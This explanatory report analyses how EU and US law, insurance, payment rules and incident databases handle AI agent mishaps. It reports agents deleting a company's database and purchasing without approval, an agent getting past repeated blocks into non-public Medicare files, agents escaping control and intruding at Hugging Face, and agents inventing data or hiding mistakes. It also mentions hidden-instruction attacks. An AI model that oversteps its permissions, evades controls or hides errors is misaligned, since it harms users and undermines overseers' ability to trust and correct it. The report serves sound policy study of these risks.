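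In August, when California's legislative session was almost over, OpenAI asked the state to widen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the Medicare access, in which the agent read non-public program files. It would not cover the wiki, which had no access controls to bypass, or the egg purchase. It would also not cover the PocketOS deletion, because the agent destroyed its own operator's data and did not disclose anyone's secrets.

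No federal law fills the gap. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals of late 2026, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. A federal reporting duty that copied California's definition would add little for agent mistakes. A federal duty would have to count unauthorised access that injures nobody to cover the Medicare access, and ordinary business losses to cover PocketOS.

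### The OECD definition

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of legal protections for labour and intellectual property, and "harm to property, communities or the environment". These resemble the harms in the EU AI Act, but they do not have to be serious.

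The OECD distinguishes a "serious AI incident" from an AI incident, and its wording for the serious category closely resembles the EU's. It calls an event that could cause harm but has not yet done so an "AI hazard". The EU AI Act requires reports only at the highest of these three levels. According to the Commission's draft, the act "does not include reporting obligations for 'incidents'".

| Definition | PocketOS deletion | Egg purchase | Medicare access |
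|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not covered, as a coding agent is not normally high-risk | Not covered, for a similar reason | Not covered, for a similar reason |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the temporary data loss is serious harm to property | No | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach, if the code covers the internal model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes, if data count as property | Yes, since the user lost money | Probably a hazard, unless the access itself is a harm |

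The OECD definition covers the egg purchase, which almost every security and safety law leaves out, but it does not require anyone to report incidents. The OECD uses it for an incident monitor based on press reports. The monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) records the takeover as an incident. Such a broad definition works for a catalogue because adding a minor event takes little effort, but a legal duty based on it would require companies to report every unwanted grocery order.

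### The case for and against a high threshold

The main argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would produce many more reports. Al Hasan and Biswas found hundreds of safety failures in programmers' public complaints alone, and most users of agents probably never post one. The Commission argues in its draft that limiting the duty to serious incidents spares authorities reports that need no action from them. Sidhu and colleagues note that a broader duty would burden both those who report and the authorities, especially if officials had to read each report themselves.

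Another argument is that the state should concentrate on catastrophes, since companies already have good reasons to fix ordinary bugs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need to hear about critical incidents so that they can intervene before these become catastrophes. That reasoning supports collecting warnings, but three of SB 53's four clauses apply only once harm has occurred. A government trying to prevent the first catastrophic escape would learn more from a report of the Hugging Face intrusion than from one filed after people have died.

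Supporters of a lower threshold argue that harms that seem trivial individually can be severe in total. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Whether an event meets a severity threshold also depends partly on luck, because the size of the harm is a poor guide to how serious the failure was. Operator would have skipped the same approval step if the eggs had cost $31,000. The PocketOS agent would have done the same thing if Railway had not kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion would have been permanent.

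Small events can also reveal a fault that several products share. Anthropic's Cowork agent lost documents through the iCloud placeholder mistake, and OpenAI's Codex CLI made the same mistake in tests. The Cowork loss was far below the threshold of any law discussed here, but a report of it could have alerted OpenAI to the fault in its own product.

Developers could report severe events individually within 15 days and send regulators a periodic count of smaller ones, such as lost documents, sorted by cause with a few examples of each. An official could then read one summary instead of thousands of forms and still notice when agents from different companies were deleting files in the same way.

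## Product liability, payment disputes and insurance

When an AI agent's mistake costs somebody money, product liability law, payment rules and insurance determine who bears the loss. They can apply to losses far too small to concern an AI safety regulator. A claim usually creates some record of what happened, but that record mostly stays with a bank, an insurer or the lawyers, where other companies cannot learn from it.

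| Route to compensation | PocketOS deletion | Egg purchase | Medicare access | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, because it was a company's business data | No, because the loss was purely financial | No, because the victim was a public agency | A published judgment, if the case reaches a final appeal ruling |
| US payment rules | Not relevant | Doubtful | Not relevant | A dispute file at the bank |
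| Cyber insurance | Probably, if the policy covers system failures | Probably not | Probably, for a victim with a policy | A confidential claim file |

The table assumes in each case that the event had happened where the rule applies.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Operator would therefore count as a product, although its status under the Cyber Resilience Act is unclear.

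The new rules cover products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. An agent released earlier could probably still come under the new rules if its maker substantially changed it after that date. Member states also have to put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). In September, Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

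A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a claimant does not need to show that anybody attacked it. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every possible side effect, so a notice that the agent can make mistakes would not be enough. Foreseeable use includes some careless use, which might include approving a command without reading it. However, a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

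#### Business data

PocketOS could not use these rules because only individuals can claim. Its lost data would also be excluded, because the directive covers the destruction of data only if the data "are not used for professional purposes". The car-rental businesses could not claim either, for the same reasons. A self-employed programmer could claim as an individual, but not for the loss of a client database.

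The rule for data is stricter than the rule for physical property. If someone uses a laptop for both work and private life, the directive covers damage to the laptop, because it excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. Data are excluded if they have any professional use at all. According to the preamble, this is meant to avoid too many lawsuits. If an agent wiped family photographs and client invoices from the laptop, the laptop's owner could claim only for the photographs. It is less clear how the rule applies to a single mailbox that contains both private and work messages.

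Even for private data, the owner must have suffered a loss to claim compensation. If a backup restores the files at no cost, there may be no material loss. Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data would have greatly reduced any claim for the data themselves.

A claim over the egg purchase would fail because the directive does not impose liability for purely financial loss. A claim over the Medicare access would fail because only individuals can claim compensation, and Services Australia is a government agency. OpenAI could also argue that it never placed its internal agent on the market, which is a defence if the company can prove it.

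#### Evidence for the claimant

If a claim does qualify, the directive helps the claimant get evidence from the developer, which holds the logs in all these incidents. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the manufacturer may have to compile new documents from what it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

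The court also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. An agent that deletes a family's photographs while renaming folders would probably qualify. If the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove a defect, showing that one is likely can be enough. The manufacturer can contest any of these presumptions.

Much less of this evidence would reach the public. Courts can restrict access to trade secrets, and member states need only publish final judgments from appeal courts or their highest courts, which the European Commission will collect in a public database. A dispute over lost photographs will rarely reach an appeal court, and a settlement wouldn't appear in the database. The directive also doesn't require the manufacturer to report the claim to a regulator.

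### Software liability in the United States

The US has no equivalent federal law, and state courts have not settled whether software is a product for the purposes of strict liability (liability without fault). Two lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT could help settle this. Two of the ten counts in Florida's complaint are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private claimant pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. He also pleads negligence, and those claims could survive if the court decides that the software is not a product.

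A ruling that software is a product might not help a company whose agent deleted its database. Under the economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form, a buyer generally cannot use product liability law to recover purely financial losses and has to rely on the contract. The rule usually allows claims for damage to property other than the defective product. PocketOS could argue that its database was other property because it was not part of Cursor. The defendant would reply that data are not property in this sense, or that the parties should have dealt with the risk in their contract.

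Software vendors' contracts commonly exclude liability for lost data and cap other liability at the fees the customer paid over some recent period. A company that pays $100 a month under a twelve-month cap can recover at most $1,200, however much business it lost. US courts usually enforce such terms between companies, with exceptions for serious misconduct. Few companies would sue over $1,200, so a low cap also makes a public court record less likely. The EU directive forbids manufacturers from using caps against an injured individual, but this does not help business customers.

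The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, which means a substantial risk of injury to the public. Pure data loss does not meet that test, and it is doubtful whether software sold on its own is a consumer product under the act. The duty is more likely to apply if an agent controls a physical product, such as a heater, and a mistake by the agent could burn somebody.

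### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on different legal grounds on 16 November 2026 over the intrusion at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes it as deliberately broad. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

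Bonta's argument rests on what OpenAI could foresee. He alleges that the company knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that it then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it misled the public by promising strict controls. On this theory, the wrongful acts are the company's own decisions, so it doesn't matter that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta said in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

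OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky defence, because if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen it.

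The financial penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

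A court could reach a much higher figure by counting each misleading statement separately. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order on testing would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

The state's investigation has already revealed the total number of these incidents, which no reporting law had done. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The total is still only a count, and Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and supplied redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. More evidence may come out as the case proceeds, though a court could keep parts of it confidential.

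A complaint is also one side's account. Bonta lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the agents' targets, which probably refers to the Medicare access. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read health records, though a reader could easily conclude from Bonta's wording that it had.

The nuisance claim would be hard to adapt to a case like PocketOS, where the harm fell on one company and its customers. The deception claim might be easier if a vendor had advertised protection against destructive commands and that protection did not work.

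### The egg purchase under US payment rules

Whether a bank has to refund an unwanted purchase depends partly on the kind of card. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and other transfers from a consumer's account. It limits the consumer's losses from an unauthorised transfer, meaning one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. Fowler's saved cards were credit cards, but Regulation E would have applied if Operator had used a debit card.

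Fowler's bank could first argue that no other "person" was involved. The older text of the regulation on GovInfo (2023) defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. On this view, Fowler made the purchase himself with a faulty tool. He could answer that OpenAI is an organisation and initiated the transfer through its agent.

He would have a good argument that Operator had no authority to buy the eggs, because he had asked it only to find them. But if the eggs arrived and he kept them, the bank could say that he had benefited.

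The biggest obstacle is that a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer had "furnished the access device" to the person who made it, according to the rule as reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*. This exclusion ends only once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised, which few consumers would think to do before an agent's first mistake. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code "or other means of access to a consumer's account". Fowler never gave Operator his card number, but he logged it in to shops that had his cards on file. He could argue that a grocery login is not a means of access to a bank account, though the bank could reply that it was one in practice.

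If the bank is right, the purchase counts as authorised even though Fowler had not approved it. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) interprets the rule the same way, including when an agent exceeds what the consumer intended. Under this reading, the regulation gives more weight to who had the credential than to what the consumer had allowed.

*New Reg E Liability* (2026), an article by another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, notes that banks can also be liable for an "incorrect" transfer. Operator told Fowler the wrong total, but the bank would have paid the amount the merchant requested, so the mistake was in the agent's message, not the transfer.

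#### Credit cards

Fowler's actual purchase would come under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which treat a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority depends on what others could reasonably believe, and Instacart saw a logged-in customer with a valid card. Goodwin concludes that this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

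A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Fowler might have got his money back by refusing delivery of the eggs. That remedy depends on what happens to the goods after purchase, so it would be less useful if an agent had bought something delivered instantly, such as a software subscription.

These readings are still uncertain. The CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, says existing protections have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. Its members have an interest in the answer, since they may have to cover the losses.

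### Consent in Europe and contracts made by software

The EU's second Payment Services Directive has a simpler test. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in a form agreed with the payment provider. If the payer denies consenting, the provider must prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that the card was used is not necessarily enough.

This test suits Fowler's case better because it depends on consent to the payment, not on whether software is a person. He had agreed to a search but not to spending $31.43. A bank could still argue that he had agreed to treat the use of a saved card as consent, and had then given the agent access to his saved cards. European rules also often require the payer to confirm an online card payment, for example in a banking app. Such a check could have stopped the purchase, though small amounts and some other payments can be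 exempt.

Whether Fowler owed Instacart anything is a separate question of contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, a contract can be formed by an "electronic agent", which means any program that acts without human review. Operator easily fits that definition, so Instacart probably had a valid contract with Fowler.

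UETA lets an individual cancel a mistaken transaction only if they made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it. Fowler's own agent made this error, so he would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually protects a seller who had no reason to notice anything wrong.

### Rules for agent purchases in 2026

Card networks have begun to write rules for agents, but the rules do not yet settle who pays for an unwanted purchase. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms on 24 October without creating separate dispute rules. American Express has launched Agent Purchase Protection, according to State of AI, an anonymously run site.

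In Europe, the proposed Digital Fairness Act of 11 November covers consumer contracts that AI agents make. Chargeflow says the act would require settings that let consumers control their agents, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. A spending limit or a required confirmation step would have prevented the egg purchase. The proposal still has to go through the European Parliament and the Council.

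Payment disputes could become a good source of data on agents that overspend, because banks already process them in large numbers and card networks monitor how many each merchant receives. But Visa's programmes have no separate thresholds for agents, and a purchase that a customer reports as unauthorised may be counted as fraud. A reason code for "my agent bought this without permission" would make it possible to count these cases without requiring anyone to file a new report.

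### Security failures and system failures in cyber insurance

A cyber insurance policy pays only if an event it describes, which insurers call a trigger, has occurred. A "security failure" trigger typically requires something like unauthorised access or malicious software. A "system failure" trigger covers accidents such as software bugs, misconfigurations and failed updates, according to Insurer Brain's *System failure coverage*, an insurance reference page. According to the same page, many early cyber policies covered only security breaches.

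If PocketOS had such an early policy, it would face the same problem as under the federal incident definition, because the agent used a valid token. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* calls this "the PocketOS problem" and warns that a policy may have no trigger if there is no intruder. This is a risk for policies that cover only security failures, but the piece overstates it for cyber insurance in general.

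PocketOS would have a much better claim under system failure cover, since a token with excessive permissions is easy to describe as a misconfiguration. The insurer might object that no system had failed, because Railway's software carried out a valid request. The result would depend on whether the policy's definition of system failure includes operating mistakes or only technical faults.

Even a successful insurance claim may not cover the full loss. Policies often cover lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and they may set a lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million in total cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

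The law firm Morgan Lewis discusses a harder case in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). A company lets an agent into its network to find and repair weaknesses, and the agent exploits one, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The agent's initial access was authorised, but the policy might still pay for the resulting data breach. The firm expects more difficulty when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which may look more like a professional mistake than a cyber event.

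A large loss of the same kind as the egg purchase could be difficult to insure because it would involve no break-in or system failure, and crime insurance normally requires theft or fraud.

A victim of somebody else's agent, such as the owner of a portal like Medicare's, has a more conventional claim because the access was plainly unauthorised. Still, the law firm Reed Smith warns in *Navigating cyber risk* that most policies refer to unauthorised access by a person, so an insurer might argue that an AI agent does not count as one. This argument seems weak when a company was running the agent, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute. The insurer Coalition says its policy defines a security failure to include AI-specific events.

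#### AI exclusions

Some insurers are moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions* quotes their shared definition, which covers a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. A coding agent easily fits this definition because it acts by writing commands.

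These exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage that a business causes to others. They probably change little for lost data, because under the standard form "electronic data is not tangible property". A business whose agent deleted a customer's database would have had trouble claiming for the loss even before 2026. The exclusions matter more if an agent causes physical harm, for example by operating a machine wrongly.

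#### What insurers could learn

Insurers may end up with better evidence than regulators. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals, because a claim may depend on them. The same logs are needed to work out whether an agent had authority.

Claim files are confidential, however, and there is still little historical data on losses from autonomous systems. Insurers could publish yearly totals by cause without naming customers. Readers would need to interpret these totals carefully, because policyholders have a reason to describe an event in whatever way gets the claim paid. A policyholder might report the same deletion as unauthorised access under one policy and as a misconfiguration under another.

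### User error or a defective agent

The companies involved in an incident often disagree about whether the agent was defective or the user had set it up badly. One of the best-documented disputes is over the AWS outage of December 2025, which journalists blamed on Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, and Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the Financial Times' account, reports that engineers let the tool make changes on its own, with an operator's permissions and no compulsory review by a colleague, and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

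Amazon blamed user error in its published rebuttal and acknowledged only a limited disruption to one service in one region, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

Amazon's explanation deserves some weight because the company has the logs. But Amazon also had good reasons to protect Kiro's reputation, since it sells the tool and, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports, its managers had set a target for 80% of staff to use AI coding tools every week.

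If the Financial Times' account is right, either narrower permissions or a better decision by Kiro would alone have prevented the outage, so identifying a change that would have avoided the harm cannot settle who was to blame. That depends on what a user can reasonably expect from the agent. An engineer who gives a colleague broad access still expects the colleague not to delete a live system, but would not expect that judgment from a simple script. Amazon sells Kiro as more capable than a script, which makes "user error" a less complete explanation. The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review compulsory only after the incidents, which is a sensible response whether the permissions or Kiro's decision was to blame.

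At Amazon, the vendor and the user were the same company. When they are different companies, whether an incident is labeled user error or AI error can decide who pays. A vendor that proves user error may owe less, and under the EU directive a court can reduce an individual's compensation for the same reason. The customer's insurer, however, might be more willing to pay for user error, because a misconfiguration is a typical system failure, while an AI error could fall under an exclusion. The customer could therefore have reason to blame the agent when writing to the vendor and its own settings when writing to the insurer. Both letters could be accurate, but anyone who later read only one would miss part of the explanation.

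## Voluntary reporting schemes, vulnerability lists and incident databases

Banks and insurers mostly keep their files on agents' mistakes private. Someone who wants others to learn from a mistake can voluntarily report it to a vulnerability list, a company's bug bounty or a public incident database. Vulnerability lists and most bounties cover exploitable flaws, so an agent's bad decision usually doesn't qualify. Incident databases accept accidents, but an entry may contain errors. Technology companies have also drafted plans for a confidential exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would apply regardless of intent but might not cover a company whose agent deletes the company's own data.

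| Channel | PocketOS deletion | Egg purchase | Medicare access | Who reads the report, and what record results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Only a related weakness, such as the token's excessive power | Only if someone could make the agent skip approval | The server flaw, if other organisations use the same product | Usually the product's maker; a public record of the flaw |
| Bug bounty | Only a related weakness | Possibly, under OpenAI's safety programme | The server flaw, if the portal's owner offered a bounty | The company's staff; a private file unless the company publishes it |
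| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human editors; a public entry |
| OECD monitor | Yes | Eligible, because the user lost money | Eligible, at least as a hazard | AI that classifies press reports; a public entry |
| SAFE draft | Doubtful | No | Yes, if the agent's operator were a member | Analysts at the exchange; a confidential report, and sometimes a public one |

### The CVE list

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Several hundred organisations assign these numbers, many of them software makers numbering flaws in their own products. A flaw in a product qualifies only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

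The PocketOS agent's decision to delete a storage volume would normally fail this test, because it gave an attacker nothing to exploit. It would also be awkward to record, because a CVE record names the affected product and versions. That works when every copy of a version has the same fault, but the same model may delete a database in one session and ask for permission in the next.

The weaknesses that made the deletion possible are more likely to qualify as vulnerabilities. Anyone who stole the PocketOS token could have done far more damage than Crane expected, and security specialists would recognise that as a weakness even if no agent were involved. Railway could reply that the token worked as designed and that narrower tokens existed. The missing 48-hour delay is a weaker candidate, because a service that immediately carries out a valid deletion request is working as intended.

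Whether Operator's unapproved purchase revealed a vulnerability depends on why the agent skipped the approval step. If hidden text on a shopping page could make it skip that step, an attacker could exploit that. EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that could be exploited through hidden instructions, has a CVE number. But if Operator sometimes fails to ask for approval without anyone interfering, a vendor would probably call that a malfunction.

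The Medicare portal had a conventional vulnerability, because an outsider could make its server run instructions, but the CVE list is for products that other people can obtain. If Services Australia built the faulty software only for itself, the flaw would probably not get a CVE number. Even if it did, the record would describe the flaw and might not mention that an agent had used it.

### Bug bounties and reports to developers

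In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety and security policies of 11 AI developers and found that eight of the developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, explicitly mention bounties.

The programmes differ in what they accept:

- Microsoft pays for significant security issues. Its security portal also accepts reports of potential incidents, which can be anonymous.
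- Anthropic runs private programmes for security flaws and for vulnerabilities in its models. Users can email other safety problems to a separate address.
- Google launched a reward programme for AI products in October 2025 with a category called "rogue actions". The name seems to fit agent mistakes, but Google used it for attacks that change a victim's account or data.
- OpenAI introduced a Safety Bug Bounty in 2026 that covers "agentic AI risks", according to the news digest *Guide AI Behavior and Report Agentic Vulnerabilities with OpenAI Initiatives* (2026).

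OpenAI's programme seems the most likely of the four to accept a case like the egg purchase, because the digest describes these risks as ways that autonomous models might deviate, which need not involve an attacker. A researcher would probably still have to show that the failure was repeatable and harmful, which Fowler might have struggled to do with a single unwanted purchase.

In September, OpenAI also announced a framework for reporting misalignment, which Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes as open to users. On the same day, it disclosed six incidents in which agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes. These reports can document accidents that would never qualify for a CVE number. But all six incidents involved systems still under development, and OpenAI decides which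 of its incidents to publish.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that researchers often report a flaw to only one company when it affects several. It proposes a standard report for AI flaws and a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected company. Its idea of a flaw includes more than security problems, so the scheme could cover the iCloud placeholder mistake, which both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products made. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake as a general fault rather than one user's bad luck.

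### How VERIS classifies accidents

Many security teams describe incidents with VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which is a coding scheme rather than a place to send reports. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, developed it and uses it for its annual study of data breaches. Each record shows who acted, what they did, what asset they affected and which security property they compromised.

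VERIS classifies accidents as "Error", a type of action alongside hacking and malware that includes misconfigurations, programming errors and malfunctions. Actors can be external, internal or business partners, and they do not have to be malicious. An analyst could therefore record the PocketOS deletion as an error by an internal actor that made a database unavailable.

It is harder to record that the actor was an agent. The standard VERIS list of internal actors consists of human roles, such as developer, system administrator and end user. An analyst could choose "other" or name the developer who was using the agent, but neither choice would let a reader find agent incidents. Organisations can add their own fields to VERIS, but if each company invented its own label for agents, their records would be hard to combine.

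The error category also excludes deliberate choices that later prove unwise. The PocketOS agent chose to delete the volume, so a strict analyst might hesitate to call the deletion an error. "Malfunction" is probably the best option, although it would group the agent's decision with a failed hard drive.

The Medicare access would probably count as hacking by an external actor. VERIS defines hacking as intentional, and an analyst could infer intent from the way the agent got past repeated blocks, even though nobody had told it to break in. The egg purchase does not fit VERIS well. The closest option is a "fraudulent transaction", listed under harm to integrity, but nobody committed fraud.

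### Three incident collections

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls choosing the word "incident" because "accident" would have excluded intended harm and a "vulnerability" is not an event. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report. People review it, and people and machines classify it. By May 2026 the database had 6,173 reports. Several news articles about one event can each count as a report, so this is not the number of incidents.

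The word "alleged" lets editors record an event without first establishing its cause. An entry on the deleted season of *The Challenge Sverige*, for example, could have included both the first reports and the broadcaster's later denial. However, a count of entries may include false allegations.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Companies submit incidents from their own systems, and participants receive anonymised versions. The scheme can collect incidents that the press never hears about, but outsiders cannot check them. It is linked to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, and those techniques would not explain why the PocketOS agent deleted the wrong thing.

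The OECD's monitor relies on published news and uses AI to write its summaries and explain its classifications. Its entry on PocketOS shows that this can be both useful and unreliable. The entry classifies the deletion as an incident because it harmed property and the communities relying on the service. It therefore treats lost business data as harm to property, while the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents leaves open whether such a loss qualifies. But a notice on the page says its contents should not be taken as the official views of the OECD or its members.

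The entry lists businesses and consumers as affected and classifies the harm as economic and reputational. It gives the industry as real estate, although PocketOS's customers rent out cars. The summary calls the company a "rental management platform", which probably explains the mistake. Someone looking for incidents in the car-rental business could easily miss this one. The summary also reports that "all backups" were deleted, but Railway later said it had kept disaster backups elsewhere.

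These errors do not change the basic story, and the monitor recorded an accident that most official systems would have missed. But the entry's categories do not show whether there was an attacker or what the agent had permission to do, so a researcher would have to get both facts from the text or the linked articles.

The monitor's similar entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), attributes the losses to the model misreading instructions and permissions. It combines deletions that affected users around the world, whereas PocketOS has its own entry. If a researcher counted each entry as one incident, the total would be a poor measure of how many people had lost data.

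The boundary between accidents and vulnerabilities also causes trouble for AI reporting schemes. *Mind the Gap* (2024) observes that most of them do not focus on security. An article on the OECD's AI policy site suggests keeping safety and security reporting separate but compatible, with a clear way to pass a report from one to the other. Under that arrangement, a report about PocketOS's lost car bookings could have gone to an incident database, while the problem with Railway's tokens went to someone who could fix it.

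### The SAFE draft

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that promotes open tools for AI security, has proposed a working group called SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft proposal on 4 August and invited comments. Participants would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for safeguards that repeatedly failed. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for everyone to use.

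According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident in which an AI system

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and adds that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not remove the duty to report. Tests can accidentally reach the real world. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had left some of its evaluations connected to the internet and that three models had attacked real targets.

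#### Whether SAFE covers a company's own data

The Medicare access clearly fits the first condition. The egg purchase does not, because Fowler had logged the agent in to Instacart and no confidential information leaked.

The PocketOS case is more difficult because its data were on a third party's system, Railway. The condition more naturally describes an agent entering a system that its operator has no right to use, whereas PocketOS owned the account and Railway accepted its token. But the agent had no permission to delete anything there, so a literal reader could argue that it accessed a third party's system without authorisation. That argument for reporting would disappear if PocketOS had kept the database on its own computers, even though the agent's mistake and the loss would be the same.

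A company might still be able to report such a deletion voluntarily. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes the reporting channel as accepting agent misbehaviour as well as security incidents. Adding "destroys data without authorisation" to the list of reportable events would make clear that such deletions qualify and cover the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

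#### Evidence and deadlines

Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Permissions are especially useful for investigating accidents because they help show both what the agent was allowed to do and what it was technically able to do. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the program around the model, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Large companies can already collect such records. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber uses a system that reconstructs the causes of an agent's actions across more than 200,000 sessions a day.

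The draft sets these steps:

1. Notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a separate limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.
2. Send SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate. Security, legal and investigative constraints can prevent this.
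4. Provide an update on the remedy within 90 days.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August. If the four-day period had started then, SAFE would have received a report by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The requirement to notify the victim as soon as possible would have made even more of a difference than the deadline.

The 30-day report is less certain to appear. A company that expects a lawsuit can plausibly cite legal constraints, and accidents that harm outsiders are the most likely to lead to lawsuits.

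#### Legal protection for reporters

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million reports, as a model, but SAFE lacks some of its protections. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* explains that NASA, rather than the regulator, holds the aviation reports and removes identifying details, and that the law protects qualifying reporters from the regulator's penalties. SAFE's draft says "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company that preserved detailed logs for SAFE might later have to give them to a claimant's lawyers.

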